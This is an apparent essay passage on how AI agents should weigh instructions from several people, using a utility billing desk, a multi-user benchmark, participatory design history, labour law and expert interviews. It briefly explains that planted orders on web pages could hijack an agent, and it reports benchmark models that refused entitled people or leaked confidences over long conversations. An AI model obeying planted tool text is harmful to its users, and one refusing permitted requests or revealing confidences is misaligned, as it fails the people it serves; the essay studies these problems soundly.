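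Written advice from clerks may have no authority. Suppose they keep a file of tips, such as booking a meter reading after two estimated bills, and the agent reads the file during a call. Under the 2025 version, text that arrives through a tool has no authority as an instruction unless someone higher up has granted it. This rule makes sense because an attacker could otherwise control the agent by planting orders on a web page. But it also means that the clerks' tip counts as an instruction only if the manager or the developer has told the agent to follow the file.

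The utility can easily fix this by putting the clerks' rule on estimated bills in the developer's message, beside the manager's target. The rule would then have as much authority as the target, because a message's authority depends on where the application places it, not on its author's job title. The clerks can't do this themselves, because they need someone who controls that message to include their rule.

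OpenAI's case for giving developers so much freedom applies less well to employees. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users to do worse in an open market. A shopper who dislikes one store's chatbot can go to another store, but a clerk can't choose a different agent without changing jobs, and the customer of a regional utility may have no other supplier. A developer can restrict such people without losing them as users, so competition will not penalize the developer as OpenAI expects.

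### Tests with several users

Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 language models handle several people at once. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, simulates three kinds of office situation in which staff have authority levels from 1 (an intern) to 10 (a top executive).

In the instruction-following task, a model receives everyone's requests together. A chief executive might order that development of a new model stop and ask for an announcement, while an engineer wants to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. The model must list the requests it accepts and then carry them out. Each request includes a requirement that a program can check, such as a limit of 100 words. In the access-control task, the model guards confidential information such as salaries. It should answer the head of human resources and refuse an engineer, even one who falsely claims to have permission. In the scheduling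 task, the model must find a meeting time by asking people who may not mention all their commitments at first.

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. GLM-5.3, which had the best average over all three tasks, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

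Disagreement between users may not fully explain the errors. Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting cases on four older models, giving each model only one top-ranked person's request at a time. If the competing requests had caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. It did for Qwen3-30B, by 11.0 points, and for GPT-4o-mini, by 5.8. But GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7.1 points worse. For those two, the conflicting cases may have contained harder requests. Adding a verified list of who held what authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

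The scheduling results give clearer evidence that serving several people is hard in itself. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. When the researchers kept the constraints the same but had one organiser speak for everybody, the four older models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points. An agent that serves many clerks would have to remember which clerk said what, as well as decide who should prevail.

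On access control, some models protected secrets by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy but only 60.4% for serving people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1%, but its privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth. This difference matters to a clerk who tells a shared agent in confidence that she is struggling with her workload, because the agent might reveal it to her manager.

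The newest models in the study are no longer the best available. Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4. These would probably do better, because scores rose considerably between older and newer models in several families. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were much worse than GPT-5.1 at choosing between requests.

The authority numbers in the benchmark largely follow seniority, but Yang and colleagues call this fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation." They think a real organisation should base authority on an explicit policy that others can inspect, covering who owns a task, who has delegated it and who has consented. They also think people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They warn that using rank alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

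In one experiment, they also gave the most junior job title the highest authority and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. An intern or other junior employee was in charge in 294 of the 368 cases. Three of the four models tested did as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, apparently because it still deferred somewhat to senior titles. So a utility that put its clerks in charge of the rules on estimated bills could expect many models to respect that, but it should check the one it buys.

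Muses-Bench tests whether models follow an existing policy. Yang and colleagues left the harder problem of weighing different people's preferences for later work, so their results don't show how well a model would find a fair compromise between the manager and the clerks.

### Obeying the right person and knowing the task

A model could choose perfectly between requests on Muses-Bench and still run the billing desk badly. The benchmark's correct answers depend on who gave an instruction and whether it serves the stated objective, but not on whether the chief executive understood the work. The agent that took Monday's call obeyed the right person under almost any hierarchy.

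An agent that obeys a mistaken manager perfectly can leave her worse off by her own standards. Suppose her true weights are 2 for speed, 1 for preventing repeat calls and 1 for hardship, but she believes that a closed call stays closed and that preventing repeat calls takes no effort. She therefore gives the agent weights of 2, 0 and 1. It puts 9.6 units into speed, none into preventing repeat calls and 2.4 into hardship. By her true weights, the result is worth 7.75, compared with the 8.49 she could have had.

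If the agent instead averaged her mistaken weights with the clerks' honest ones, it would divide its effort 6.4, 2.8 and 2.8, and her value would be 8.40. She would do better by sharing control with people whose priorities differ from hers than by having the agent do exactly what she asked. This works because the clerks happen to push effort towards the goal she has overlooked. Once somebody explained her mistake, averaging would no longer benefit her, since she would get 8.49 by deciding alone and only 8.12 by averaging. Even then, she might still owe the clerks a say.

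Combining people's wishes is more complicated when their beliefs also differ. Harsanyi's weighted sum assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell dropped this assumption in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). They showed that an arrangement that no alternative could improve on in everyone's view will shift weight over time towards whoever's beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

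For example, the manager might expect one caller in ten to ring back, and the clerks three in ten. Both sides start with equal weight. Each caller who rings back triples the clerks' weight relative to the manager's, because the clerks thought this three times as likely, and each caller who doesn't multiplies it by seven-ninths. Both sides could accept this rule beforehand because each expects to be right. If 12 of the first 40 callers ring back, as the clerks predicted, the clerks' weight will be more than 400 times the manager's.

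If the clerks forecast repeat calls better than the manager, they would in effect win control over how to balance the queue against household debt. But predicting repeat calls well gives nobody a better claim to decide that balance. It would be simpler to separate the forecast from the decision. The agent could report to both sides how many callers ring back, use that figure to correct the manager's forecast, and leave the weights to whoever is entitled to set them.

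Separating information from instructions would also make the chain of command less of an obstacle to practitioners. When a clerk writes that two estimated bills in a row usually lead to a third, the agent can use that fact to serve the manager's goal without treating it as an order. Rank should decide which instruction the agent follows, but it is a poor guide to who is right about the meters. Researchers have built agents that consult several colleagues on one user's behalf, and in those systems the colleagues supply information without becoming principals. The billing clerks could do the same even if the utility gave them no other role.

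Someone would still need to consult them. The agent can report how many people call back only if the utility counts them, and a manager who thinks people don't call back after a call is closed has had no reason to start counting them.

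## Participatory design and workers' legal say

If the manager has no reason to count repeat calls, the clerks could count them and take the figures to her. Scandinavian trade unions tried something similar in the 1970s, when employers began to plan factory work by computer. With researchers' help, the unions investigated the new systems themselves and later tried to design their own. *Participatory design*, in which the people who will use a system help decide what it does, grew out of this work.

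### Metalworkers, locomotives and newspapers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on computers at work. Its best-known researcher was the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. According to Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, the first plan imitated the studies that managers and consultants commissioned, with researchers investigating and local union branches commenting. Union members then found that they could not use the results in their factories, so branches at four workplaces chose the problems instead, and the researchers helped them. Groups of members met at least twice a week, starting with problems that every worker knew. One group evaluated a production information system that the company was still developing, and another proposed a different way to organise an assembly line.

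The best-known result was a set of agreements. A national one, signed in April 1975, required managers to tell employees about computer systems, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect. It also gave employees' representatives access to the documentation. Workers elected "data shop stewards", a new kind of union representative, to use these rights.

A Swedish successor, DEMOS, began in 1975 and worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. At the repair shop, the State Railways wanted a system called ISA-KLAR to issue work orders automatically. Management's project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed the repair workers about how they did their jobs. The groups split the tasks into small steps and added standard timings from other companies. The resulting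 orders could list steps such as fetching two tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin.

In 1976 the union set up its own 14-member group. The group first asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings, but they soon agreed that the bigger threat was to the repair workers' skill. The group's report also listed problems that managers would presumably have wanted to fix, such as tools and spare parts that were missing when needed. The union raised these problems in management's project groups, but the question of who would plan the work never reached the agenda. The union then demanded that ISA-KLAR stop until the two sides had an agreement, and management officially accepted.

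New planning groups, in which repair workers did most of the design, proposed that teams plan their own work and that everyone learn the whole job, from dismantling an engine to reassembling it. A review ten years later found that the shop had moved in the union's direction. It credited the union's ideas, the agreement, and a new managing director who largely shared the union's view of efficiency, so nobody can say how much the investigation achieved by itself.

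*Prototyping and Active User Involvement* points out that many of these early projects started after management had already introduced a system, when workers could do little about its design. UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986, tried to start earlier. Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers set out to develop their own technology for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011) describes a laboratory in Stockholm where typographers and computer scientists sat side by side. In 1983 the project published a list of what workers should require of new systems, and unions used it in bargaining. The project also contributed to a commercial system, which the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet tried out.

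UTOPIA had little direct effect on the industry, partly because the supplier ran short of money and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. Public bodies paid for most of the project, and its industrial partners included a state-owned publisher and a Social Democratic newspaper. Ehn, who led it, admits that ordinary companies did not offer such conditions. Typographers and journalists disagreed over who should do which work on the new machines, and Ehn thought this rivalry between unions might do more to defeat the project's aims than the newspaper owners would.

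Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that far more graphic workers had kept their occupation in Sweden than in Britain or the United States. That may owe more to strong Swedish unions than to UTOPIA. Looking back after twenty years, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues write in *Co-operative Design* that work did not really become more rewarding in the early 1980s, when unions were strongest, but did later, when unions were weaker and top managers had come to support the changes that unions had once proposed. Managers may therefore have resisted some of these changes earlier because they misjudged their own interests. But computers and markets had changed too, and the same proposal may have benefited a company less in 1982.

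### Workshops, cardboard and prototypes

UTOPIA's designers began by interviewing typographers and writing system descriptions, but this went badly. A typographer could explain that the body text goes on the page before the headline, but not what makes a page look balanced. The designers made better progress once they had the typographers lay out pages on mock equipment. Techniques like this are now the most widely used part of the Scandinavian work.

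A *future workshop* helps a group work out what it wants before anyone designs a screen. The method came from German civic planning. Muller's *Participatory Design* lists its three stages as criticising the present, envisioning the future, and working out how to get there. Billing clerks, for example, might start by complaining that customers ring back angry about estimated bills. They would then set practical objections aside, and someone might imagine an AI agent that contacts customers before a wrong bill goes out. Finally, they would work out what this would require, such as access to the meter-reading calendar and a person to handle the replies.

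*Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996) describes a future workshop at the Aarhus branch of Denmark's labour inspection service, open to everyone in the office except the managers. Staff can criticise a manager's plan more freely when she is not there. However, somebody then has to persuade her, and in Aarhus a three-day seminar and a written technology proposal followed the workshop.

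A *mock-up* is a model that looks roughly like the future system but doesn't work. UTOPIA's mock-ups included wooden mice, paper menus and an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in research laboratories, but the box reminded typographers of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could discuss where a new one would fit into their work. A typographer laying out a page at a mock-up could point out that the screen was too small for a double page, or show how he cropped a picture, which he would have struggled to describe. Mock-ups are cheap, and anyone can change them with scissors. But they can also mislead users into asking for something that nobody can build, because cardboard doesn't show the technical limits of a real system.

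In *cooperative prototyping*, users try a working version of a system while the designers change it on the spot. In *Cooperative Prototyping Experiments*, Bødker and Grønbæk (1989) did this with a patient record system for municipal dental clinics. Users worked through realistic tasks, and the designers altered the prototype when something got in their way. This went well until a change required more than moving things around on the screen, and then the session broke down. In *Cooperative Prototyping*, Bødker and Grønbæk (1990) advise designers to learn from such breakdowns instead of trying to prevent them, since an interruption can reveal something about the users' work.

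AI coding agents have made that technical limit much less important. In one afternoon, a designer could now sit with a billing clerk who plays a difficult caller, rewrite the agent's instructions after each call, and connect a copy of the meter-reading calendar. But the designer still needs permission to let the real agent book readings, and although a prototype that works well may persuade the manager, it does not oblige her to adopt it.

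### Better information or more power

People recommend participation for two different reasons. Bødker notes that textbooks mostly present it as a way to learn about the work and so improve the software. The early Scandinavian projects shared that aim, but their main one was to give workers more control over their jobs. Ehn and his colleagues rejected what they called the harmony view of organisations, in which conflicts are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up, and openly took the workers' side.

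Better information is enough when the disagreement comes from a knowledge gap. If the billing manager wants accounts settled and doesn't know that estimated bills come back, an afternoon with the clerks and a prototype may solve the problem without a union agreement. At Örebro, though, the project groups gathered plenty of information from the repair workers and used it to prescribe their movements. Better interviews would have made those orders more accurate, but the conflict was over who would plan the work. The union made progress on that only by getting management to stop the system.

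Enid Mumford's sociotechnical approach, which she brought to Digital's XSEL, also gave users a part in design. Ehn objected that Swedish employers had run most of the experiments in this tradition, and had used them to reduce staff turnover and absenteeism without changing the division of authority. He still thought many of its methods were useful.

The project at the Danish labour inspection service tried to pursue both aims with managers and staff together. The office got computers that its staff had helped to adapt. Over the same period, work groups gained some freedom in how they did their work, but control became more centralised and staff had to account for more of their work in numbers. Secretaries no longer typed for the inspectors. The researchers had advised both sides, which worked while everyone trusted them, but then a new manager arrived who had no reason to. Bødker and colleagues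 later wrote that people are easily "seduced by a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up."

Giving workers more power can also be the wrong remedy. If managers and clerks know the same facts but disagree about how long customers should wait, a veto for the clerks only changes which side's priorities win. The customers did not elect the clerks' union, which represents the clerks.

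### Participation in AI projects

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) dealt with a disagreement about priorities. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, deliver surplus food to organisations that distribute it. For each donation, someone has to choose between a nearby recipient and a needier one further away. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to compare pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and other respects, and trained a model on each participant's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they then picked either the model or the rules, depending on which represented them better.

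When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the recipients and gives more points to those higher on its list. The system adds up the points, weighting them by participant group, and recommends the recipients with the highest totals. Participants felt confident that their models reflected their beliefs. The researchers tested the combined system on past donations and found that it would have distributed food more fairly. The process also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding.

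This is a good way to deal with a priority gap, because everyone accepts that both distance and need matter. The setting was also easy, since nobody stood to lose a job or a bonus and the non-profit was willing to share the decision. A company could use the same voting procedure but give the clerks' models a weight of only 2%. *Power to the People* (2022), a review of participation in AI, includes both WeBuildAI's food service and Turkopticon, a tool that lets people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate those who hire them. These ratings give the workers some protection whether or not an employer wants to hear their views.

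The *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) is for an earlier stage, when a public agency is still deciding whether to build a system. Kawakami and colleagues, some of whom had studied Allegheny's screeners, developed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates in the United States. It gives these groups questions to discuss together about a proposed system's purpose, its social and legal consequences, its data and how the agency will govern it. A screener could object at that stage that a court's decision to remove a child is a poor stand-in for danger today. The paper explains how the researchers designed the guidebook but doesn't test whether agencies that use it choose better systems. Agency leaders can also hold the discussion and still build the system over workers' objections.

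*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, a study of agents that stand in for managers, brought 13 managers and 10 workers together in six two-hour workshops. Participants wrote short stories about a future workplace where such agents were common, and the others responded in character. To stop managers from dominating, the researchers gave everyone a turn to speak, varied the order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas.

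Managers and workers agreed on a good deal, including that an agent could approve leave and expenses. Some also hoped it would pass on complaints that staff did not dare to make in person. But the two groups pictured the agent's role in meetings differently. One marketing manager imagined sending it to an important meeting during a family emergency so that the discussion could go on without her. A worker said he would leave it talking in the background with his own camera and microphone off. A manager who asked only other managers might have believed that the agent could stand in for her, when some of her staff would treat it as a recorded message. The study was small and the systems were imaginary, so this is evidence only of what the participants expected. They might pay more attention to a real agent.

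### Unpaid, late or without effect

Many AI projects now claim to be participatory. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing". They point out that people already participate in machine learning on a vast scale by labelling images or solving online puzzles, often for little or no pay and without knowing what they are helping to build. Other projects consult people briefly and then leave. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise participation as work, suit it to the setting, and keep it going for the long term if they claim it serves justice.

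Bødker made similar complaints about ordinary software in 1996. Users often took part in design on top of their normal workload, could not call a meeting of their colleagues in working hours, and had no say in the final decision. She thought this could leave them worse off than if nobody had asked them, because managers could treat their words as the views of "the users" even though their colleagues had never chosen or supported them. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation with no visible result can also wear people out. Ehn reports that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, and some were so bored that they stopped coming.

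The union at Örebro demanded that managers negotiate a project's aims before it started, that participants get the training the union thought they needed, and that the union have the means to run a parallel investigation. It wanted the cost of all this included in the investment. A utility could do something similar for its billing agent by paying for the clerks' hours, letting them choose who speaks for them, and answering each of their proposals in writing, with a reason for any refusal.

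Critics can also set the standard too high. A nurse who spends one paid morning explaining that wristbands get wet gains no lasting power over the hospital, but she may save her colleagues years of trouble. That is a good use of consultation as long as the hospital doesn't present it as the nurses' consent to the system or to having fewer nurses.

### Whether consultation improves results

The best-known survey evidence comes from the OECD, which in 2022 surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers who used AI were more likely to say it had improved their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted workers or their representatives about new technology. Consultation may have produced better systems or made people more willing to use them. But employers who consult may also be better employers in other ways, with more training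 and less pressure. Workers who like a system may also remember the consultation more favourably.

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after allowing for demographic and workplace differences. Employees tended to see a clear strategy where managers gave useful feedback and staff trusted the leadership, so Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy from how their managers behave.

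Frequent AI use was associated with 0.115 standard deviations more burnout among people who saw no clear strategy. Among those who did see one, the implied difference was about 0.04 standard deviations. Makridis describes this relationship as tending to reverse, but on these numbers it only weakens. The relationship with engagement at work does reverse, from slightly negative to clearly positive.

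Makridis also followed the same people over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament, and the engagement result weakened but persisted. That still does not establish a cause. A new manager may bring a clear AI strategy in the same month as two extra staff, and people who use AI a lot may notice the strategy more. The study also did not measure consultation, and a manager can clearly explain a plan that she never discussed with anyone.

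Experiments test the effect of participation more directly, though the classic ones are old. In 1948 Lester Coch and John French reported a test at a pyjama factory in Virginia, where output usually fell when the company changed how people did their jobs. In a group that was only told about a change, output stayed low and 17% of the workers left within 40 days. In two groups where everyone helped to plan the new job, output recovered quickly and rose about 14% above its old level, and nobody left. But the groups had fewer than twenty people each and did different kinds of work. When French and two colleagues ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, participation made no difference to output.

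In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decision-making. Compared with smaller firms, these firms became slightly more productive and more likely to survive. Resignations did not change, and job quality improved a little at most. Interviews and surveys suggested that representation helped managers and workers share information but gave workers little extra power. If so, the law did more to close knowledge gaps than to settle conflicts of interest. The law did not concern AI, and the worker representatives were usually a minority who could be outvoted.

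### What the law gives workers

The strength of a legal right depends largely on what happens when the two sides disagree. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required employers to negotiate with the local union before any major change, including new technology. If the talks failed, the employer decided. Prime Minister Olof Palme, whose government proposed the law, had called it the greatest reform since universal suffrage, but Ehn reports that many union members were disappointed.

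German law goes further on monitoring. Where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement to introduce or use technical equipment for monitoring their behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with members from both sides and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

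The right has limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the company could not see what they did there. If a German utility's billing agent recorded how long each clerk spent on the calls it passed on, the works council could refuse to let managers rank clerks by those times. But it has no similar right to decide when an account counts as settled. It could use its consent to the monitoring to bargain over that decision, if it knew about the estimated bills and thought them worth contesting.

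The EU's AI Act requires much less of employers, but it also applies in workplaces without a works council. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the rules for such systems until 2 December 2027. An agent that only answers customers' calls would normally fall outside this category, however much it changed the clerks' jobs. The Act does not give workers a right to refuse a system, though member states may give them stronger rights.

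Workers with enough bargaining power can negotiate terms that no statute gives them. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with Hollywood's studios that covered generative AI. A studio could not require a writer to use AI, and it had to disclose when material it gave a writer was AI-generated. Text produced by AI did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers could use AI if the studio consented. The agreement protected much of the writers' control over how they worked, but the studios still decided which scripts to film.

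## Asking and observing practitioners before deployment

If a billing manager wants her agent's instructions to include the clerks' knowledge, or an agreement with their union requires it, she has to find out what they know. Skilled people leave out a great deal when they describe their jobs, usually without realising it, so asking the clerks may not be enough.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach a procedure. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps that they had compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the points of clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, the same three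 experts described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted, and structured questioning recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps.

Three experts are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, and the list would also miss any step that all the surgeons forgot. But the surgeons were most likely to leave out decisions, which are what an unsupervised agent most needs to know about. Someone who has made the same decision a thousand times may no longer notice making it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, found that steps a model inferred from expert tutors' replies helped novices more than steps the experts had stated.

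### Sitting beside the clerks

In *contextual inquiry*, a designer interviews people while they work. Karen Holtzblatt and her colleagues developed the method in the 1980s at Digital, the company that built XCON. The designer sits with one clerk for a couple of hours while she takes real calls, and acts as her apprentice. When she opens last year's bills before answering a question about this month's, he asks why, then tells her what he thinks the reason is so she can correct him. Afterwards the design team reviews the notes from several clerks and groups similar observations.

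Watching a clerk at work reveals habits that nobody would think to mention in a meeting, and the lists and sticky notes around the screen. It misses whatever doesn't happen during the visit. If customers in serious debt mostly ring at the end of the month, a designer who visits on the tenth may conclude that the job consists of explaining bills. The clerk also can't explain her reasons while a customer is listening, so she has to reconstruct them after the call.

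*Workplace ethnography* takes longer because the observer spends weeks or months among the staff, as Orr did with the copier technicians, studying how they work together as well as what each of them does. Around 1990, sociologists from Lancaster University watched air traffic controllers in London, who kept a paper strip for each flight in a rack in front of them. Controllers wrote on the strips, moved them around and pushed one out of line to flag a problem, which colleagues could see at a glance. A computer could have sorted the strips, but the sociologists argued that sorting them by hand made a controller think about each flight. A redesign could easily lose this benefit because no one's job description includes it.

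An ethnographer at the billing desk would hear the clerks decide over lunch how to treat customers who have missed two instalments. But the utility may want its agent running within six weeks, and a rich description of life at the desk doesn't specify what an engineer should write in the prompt. Shorter visits, such as the four days that researchers spent with the training centre's secretaries, are a reasonable compromise, though they are likely to miss rare events, and difficult cases are often rare.

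### Going back over one incident

The *critical decision method* studies rare cases by asking practitioners about one that has already happened. It belongs to *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that the critical decision method grew out of studies of officers commanding firefighters. Researchers can't schedule an emergency to observe, and few commanders would agree to think aloud during one. Routine fires don't show what experience adds, because most trained people can handle them.

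The interviewer therefore looks for a recent incident, usually from the past three months, that a less experienced person might have handled badly. The expert tells the story once with few interruptions. The interviewer and expert then build a timeline. According to AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the American health research agency, it should record what the expert perceived and thought as well as what happened. Next they mark the moments when the expert's understanding of the situation changed, or when somebody could have acted differently. For each moment, the interviewer asks a set of questions, or probes, about what the expert saw or heard, what they were trying to achieve, whether it reminded them of an earlier case, what information they lacked, and what a novice might have done.

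The probes reflect a theory about how experts decide. Klein's commanders rarely reported considering more than one option, whereas textbook decision-makers list their options, score each one and choose the best. The commanders recognised a situation as a familiar kind, which suggested what to do, and if they had time they imagined doing it to see whether it would work. One commander, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, thought of a harness, saw that it wouldn't work, rejected another standard piece of equipment, and then settled on a ladder belt, without ever comparing the three. If experts decide like this, asking them to list the pros and cons of their options will produce an orderly answer that has little to do with how they decided. It is more useful to ask what made the situation look familiar.

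In one study, interviews with paramedics produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims, including some cues that appeared before the standard symptoms. The list became the basis for a training video. But Klein and MacGregor admit that cues are particularly hard to recover when someone decided quickly, because recognition leaves them little to recall.

Recordings can help practitioners recall their work. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) used video clips of bypass operations to prompt the memories of nine experts from three roles in the operating team. A billing desk usually records its calls already. It also wouldn't need to hire a psychologist, since Militello (2026) describes a simplified set of these methods for people who have never studied the subject.

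### A nine-minute call

Suppose the utility tries the critical decision method with an experienced clerk. The interviewer asks for a call from the past month that a new colleague might have got wrong, and she chooses one from a man who wanted a payment plan. Together they produce this timeline.

| Time | What happened | What the clerk noticed or thought |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The AI agent passed on a man who owed £480. It had no permission to set up a plan for him because an earlier one had failed. | He had missed the third payment of a £60-a-month plan in the spring, but people's luck changes. |
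| 14:03 | He offered £80 a month. | Six payments would clear the debt. This would be a quick call. |
| 14:04 | She began to read out the first payment date, and he said "fine" before she got to it. | He wasn't going to manage this. |
| 14:06 | She asked when his wages came in. He said on Fridays, and that his hours varied. | A monthly payment could fall due after a bad week. |
| 14:09 | She asked what he could pay in a bad week. He thought about it and said £10. | That was a real figure. |
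| 14:11 | She set up a payment of £10 every Saturday. | It would take 48 weeks, but he might keep it up. |

Her understanding of the call changed at 14:04, so the interviewer spends most of the hour on that moment. At first she can only say that it was obvious. They play the recording, and she points out how early the "fine" came and that he never asked when the plan would end. In her experience, people who mean to keep to a plan want to know when it will end. She says she would have accepted the £80 if he had asked, so the failed plan, which had been on her screen from the start, was not what stopped her.

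He reminded the clerk of a woman who had agreed just as quickly to pay £120 a month the previous winter. The woman's plan failed within weeks, and because it was her second, the utility passed her account to debt collectors. Between 14:03 and 14:04, the clerk's goal changed from clearing the debt to keeping him away from the collectors.

She remembers rejecting only one option, his offer of £80. When the interviewer asks what a new clerk might have done, she says they might have taken the £80, since he had offered it and it would clear the debt soonest, or referred him to the hardship scheme. She says the referral would have been a mistake, because the scheme requires proof of lost income and customers often don't ring back once someone has asked them for payslips. Her point about the scheme may be useful, but she worked it out in the interview and it probably played no part in the call.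 An analyst who wrote that she had weighed three options would make her decision look more like a textbook one than it was.

Her rule is roughly that if someone agrees to a plan too readily, you should find out when their money comes in and what they could pay in a bad week, and set the payment to match.

### What reaches the agent

A project team might turn her rule into this instruction:

> If a customer asks for a payment plan and an earlier plan has failed, do not accept the first amount they offer. Ask when their money comes in and what they could pay in a bad week. If that amount would clear the balance within 12 months, offer it, due the day after the money arrives. Otherwise, pass the call to a clerk with a note of what the customer said.

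This is much better than anything in the official procedure. The agent will need permission to set up second plans, and the billing software will have to accept weekly payments. With both changes, the agent would probably have given the man the same plan as the clerk did.

However, it would have done so for a different reason. The clerk reacted to an early "fine", while the instruction refers to a failed plan. The team could tell a voice model to listen for hasty agreement, but most teams would prefer a condition that anyone can check in the records, so the failed plan becomes a proxy for what she heard. A customer who has found a better job since his last plan failed will have to answer unnecessary questions, and one who has never had a plan and says yes to everything will get whatever he agrees to. The instruction also leaves out how she judged that £10 was a real figure. If her customer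 had said "ten, whatever" as quickly as he had said "fine", she might have asked again.

Someone on the team had to choose the 12-month limit because the interview did not provide one. The limit determines how long the utility will wait for its money. At £80 a month, the utility would have had the £480 in six months if the man had kept paying. The manager may be glad to wait eleven months for money she would otherwise never see, in which case the interview has closed a knowledge gap. If she would rather have more money sooner and accept that some plans fail, she and the clerk have different priorities.

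The clerk may also be wrong about the cue. She remembers the woman who went to the collectors, but she may have forgotten twenty people who agreed at once and paid every instalment. The utility can check, because it has recordings of last year's calls and knows which plans failed. If customers who agreed quickly kept up their payments as well as everyone else did, the team should drop the rule.

### Asking for verdicts instead of reasons

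Another approach is to give the clerk cases to decide and work out the rule from her answers. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025), a language model suggests factors that might matter, and the expert judges combinations of them. Twenty yes-or-no factors give more than a million combinations, so Kovalerchuk and Fegley reduce the number the expert must judge by assuming that an improvement in one factor never makes the verdict worse.

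For example, the clerk might decide who gets a second plan by asking whether the customer rang before missing a payment, whether his income is steady, and whether he has offered enough to clear the debt within six months. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. If she would grant a plan when only the first answer is yes, she would also grant it when one or both of the others are yes, so a single decision settles four of the eight.

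The man's call contradicts the assumption, because an offer of £80 should count as better than one of £10, but the clerk trusted it less. Kovalerchuk and Fegley recognise that factors may need rewording to fit the assumption, and the team could ask instead whether the customer can afford what he has offered. But to make that change, the team would already have to know that a generous offer can be a bad sign, and they learned that from the incident.

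### Keeping the viewpoints apart

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) outlines four steps for interviews in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should do. The analyst prepares, interviews people, documents what they said, and reconciles their views into one set of requirements. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) likewise describes an interviewer who resolves ambiguities around conflicting viewpoints and produces a list. Disagreements can easily vanish during reconciliation. For example, if the manager wants plans to end within six months and the clerks want payments that people can keep up, the analyst might write that the agent should "offer affordable plans of reasonable length".

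In the 1990s, software researchers including Anthony Finkelstein and Ian Sommerville developed methods that keep the viewpoints separate for longer. The analyst lists everyone with a stake in the system and records each party's requirements and reasons under that party's name. The analyst then compares the lists and marks any conflicts. These can stay in the document while work on the rest continues. When someone settles a conflict, the analyst records who did so and why.

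On the payment plans, the manager's entry would be six months, because the utility has to borrow to cover unpaid bills. The clerks' entry would be whatever the customer can pay in a bad week, because a customer who defaults a second time is sent to collectors. If someone then inserted a 12-month limit, it would be clear that this was a decision and who had made it. The method doesn't determine whose definition should prevail, and its entries are only as good as the interviews behind them. Whoever runs it also chooses which parties to include, and might well forget the customers.

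### What 1,500 workers said about 844 tasks

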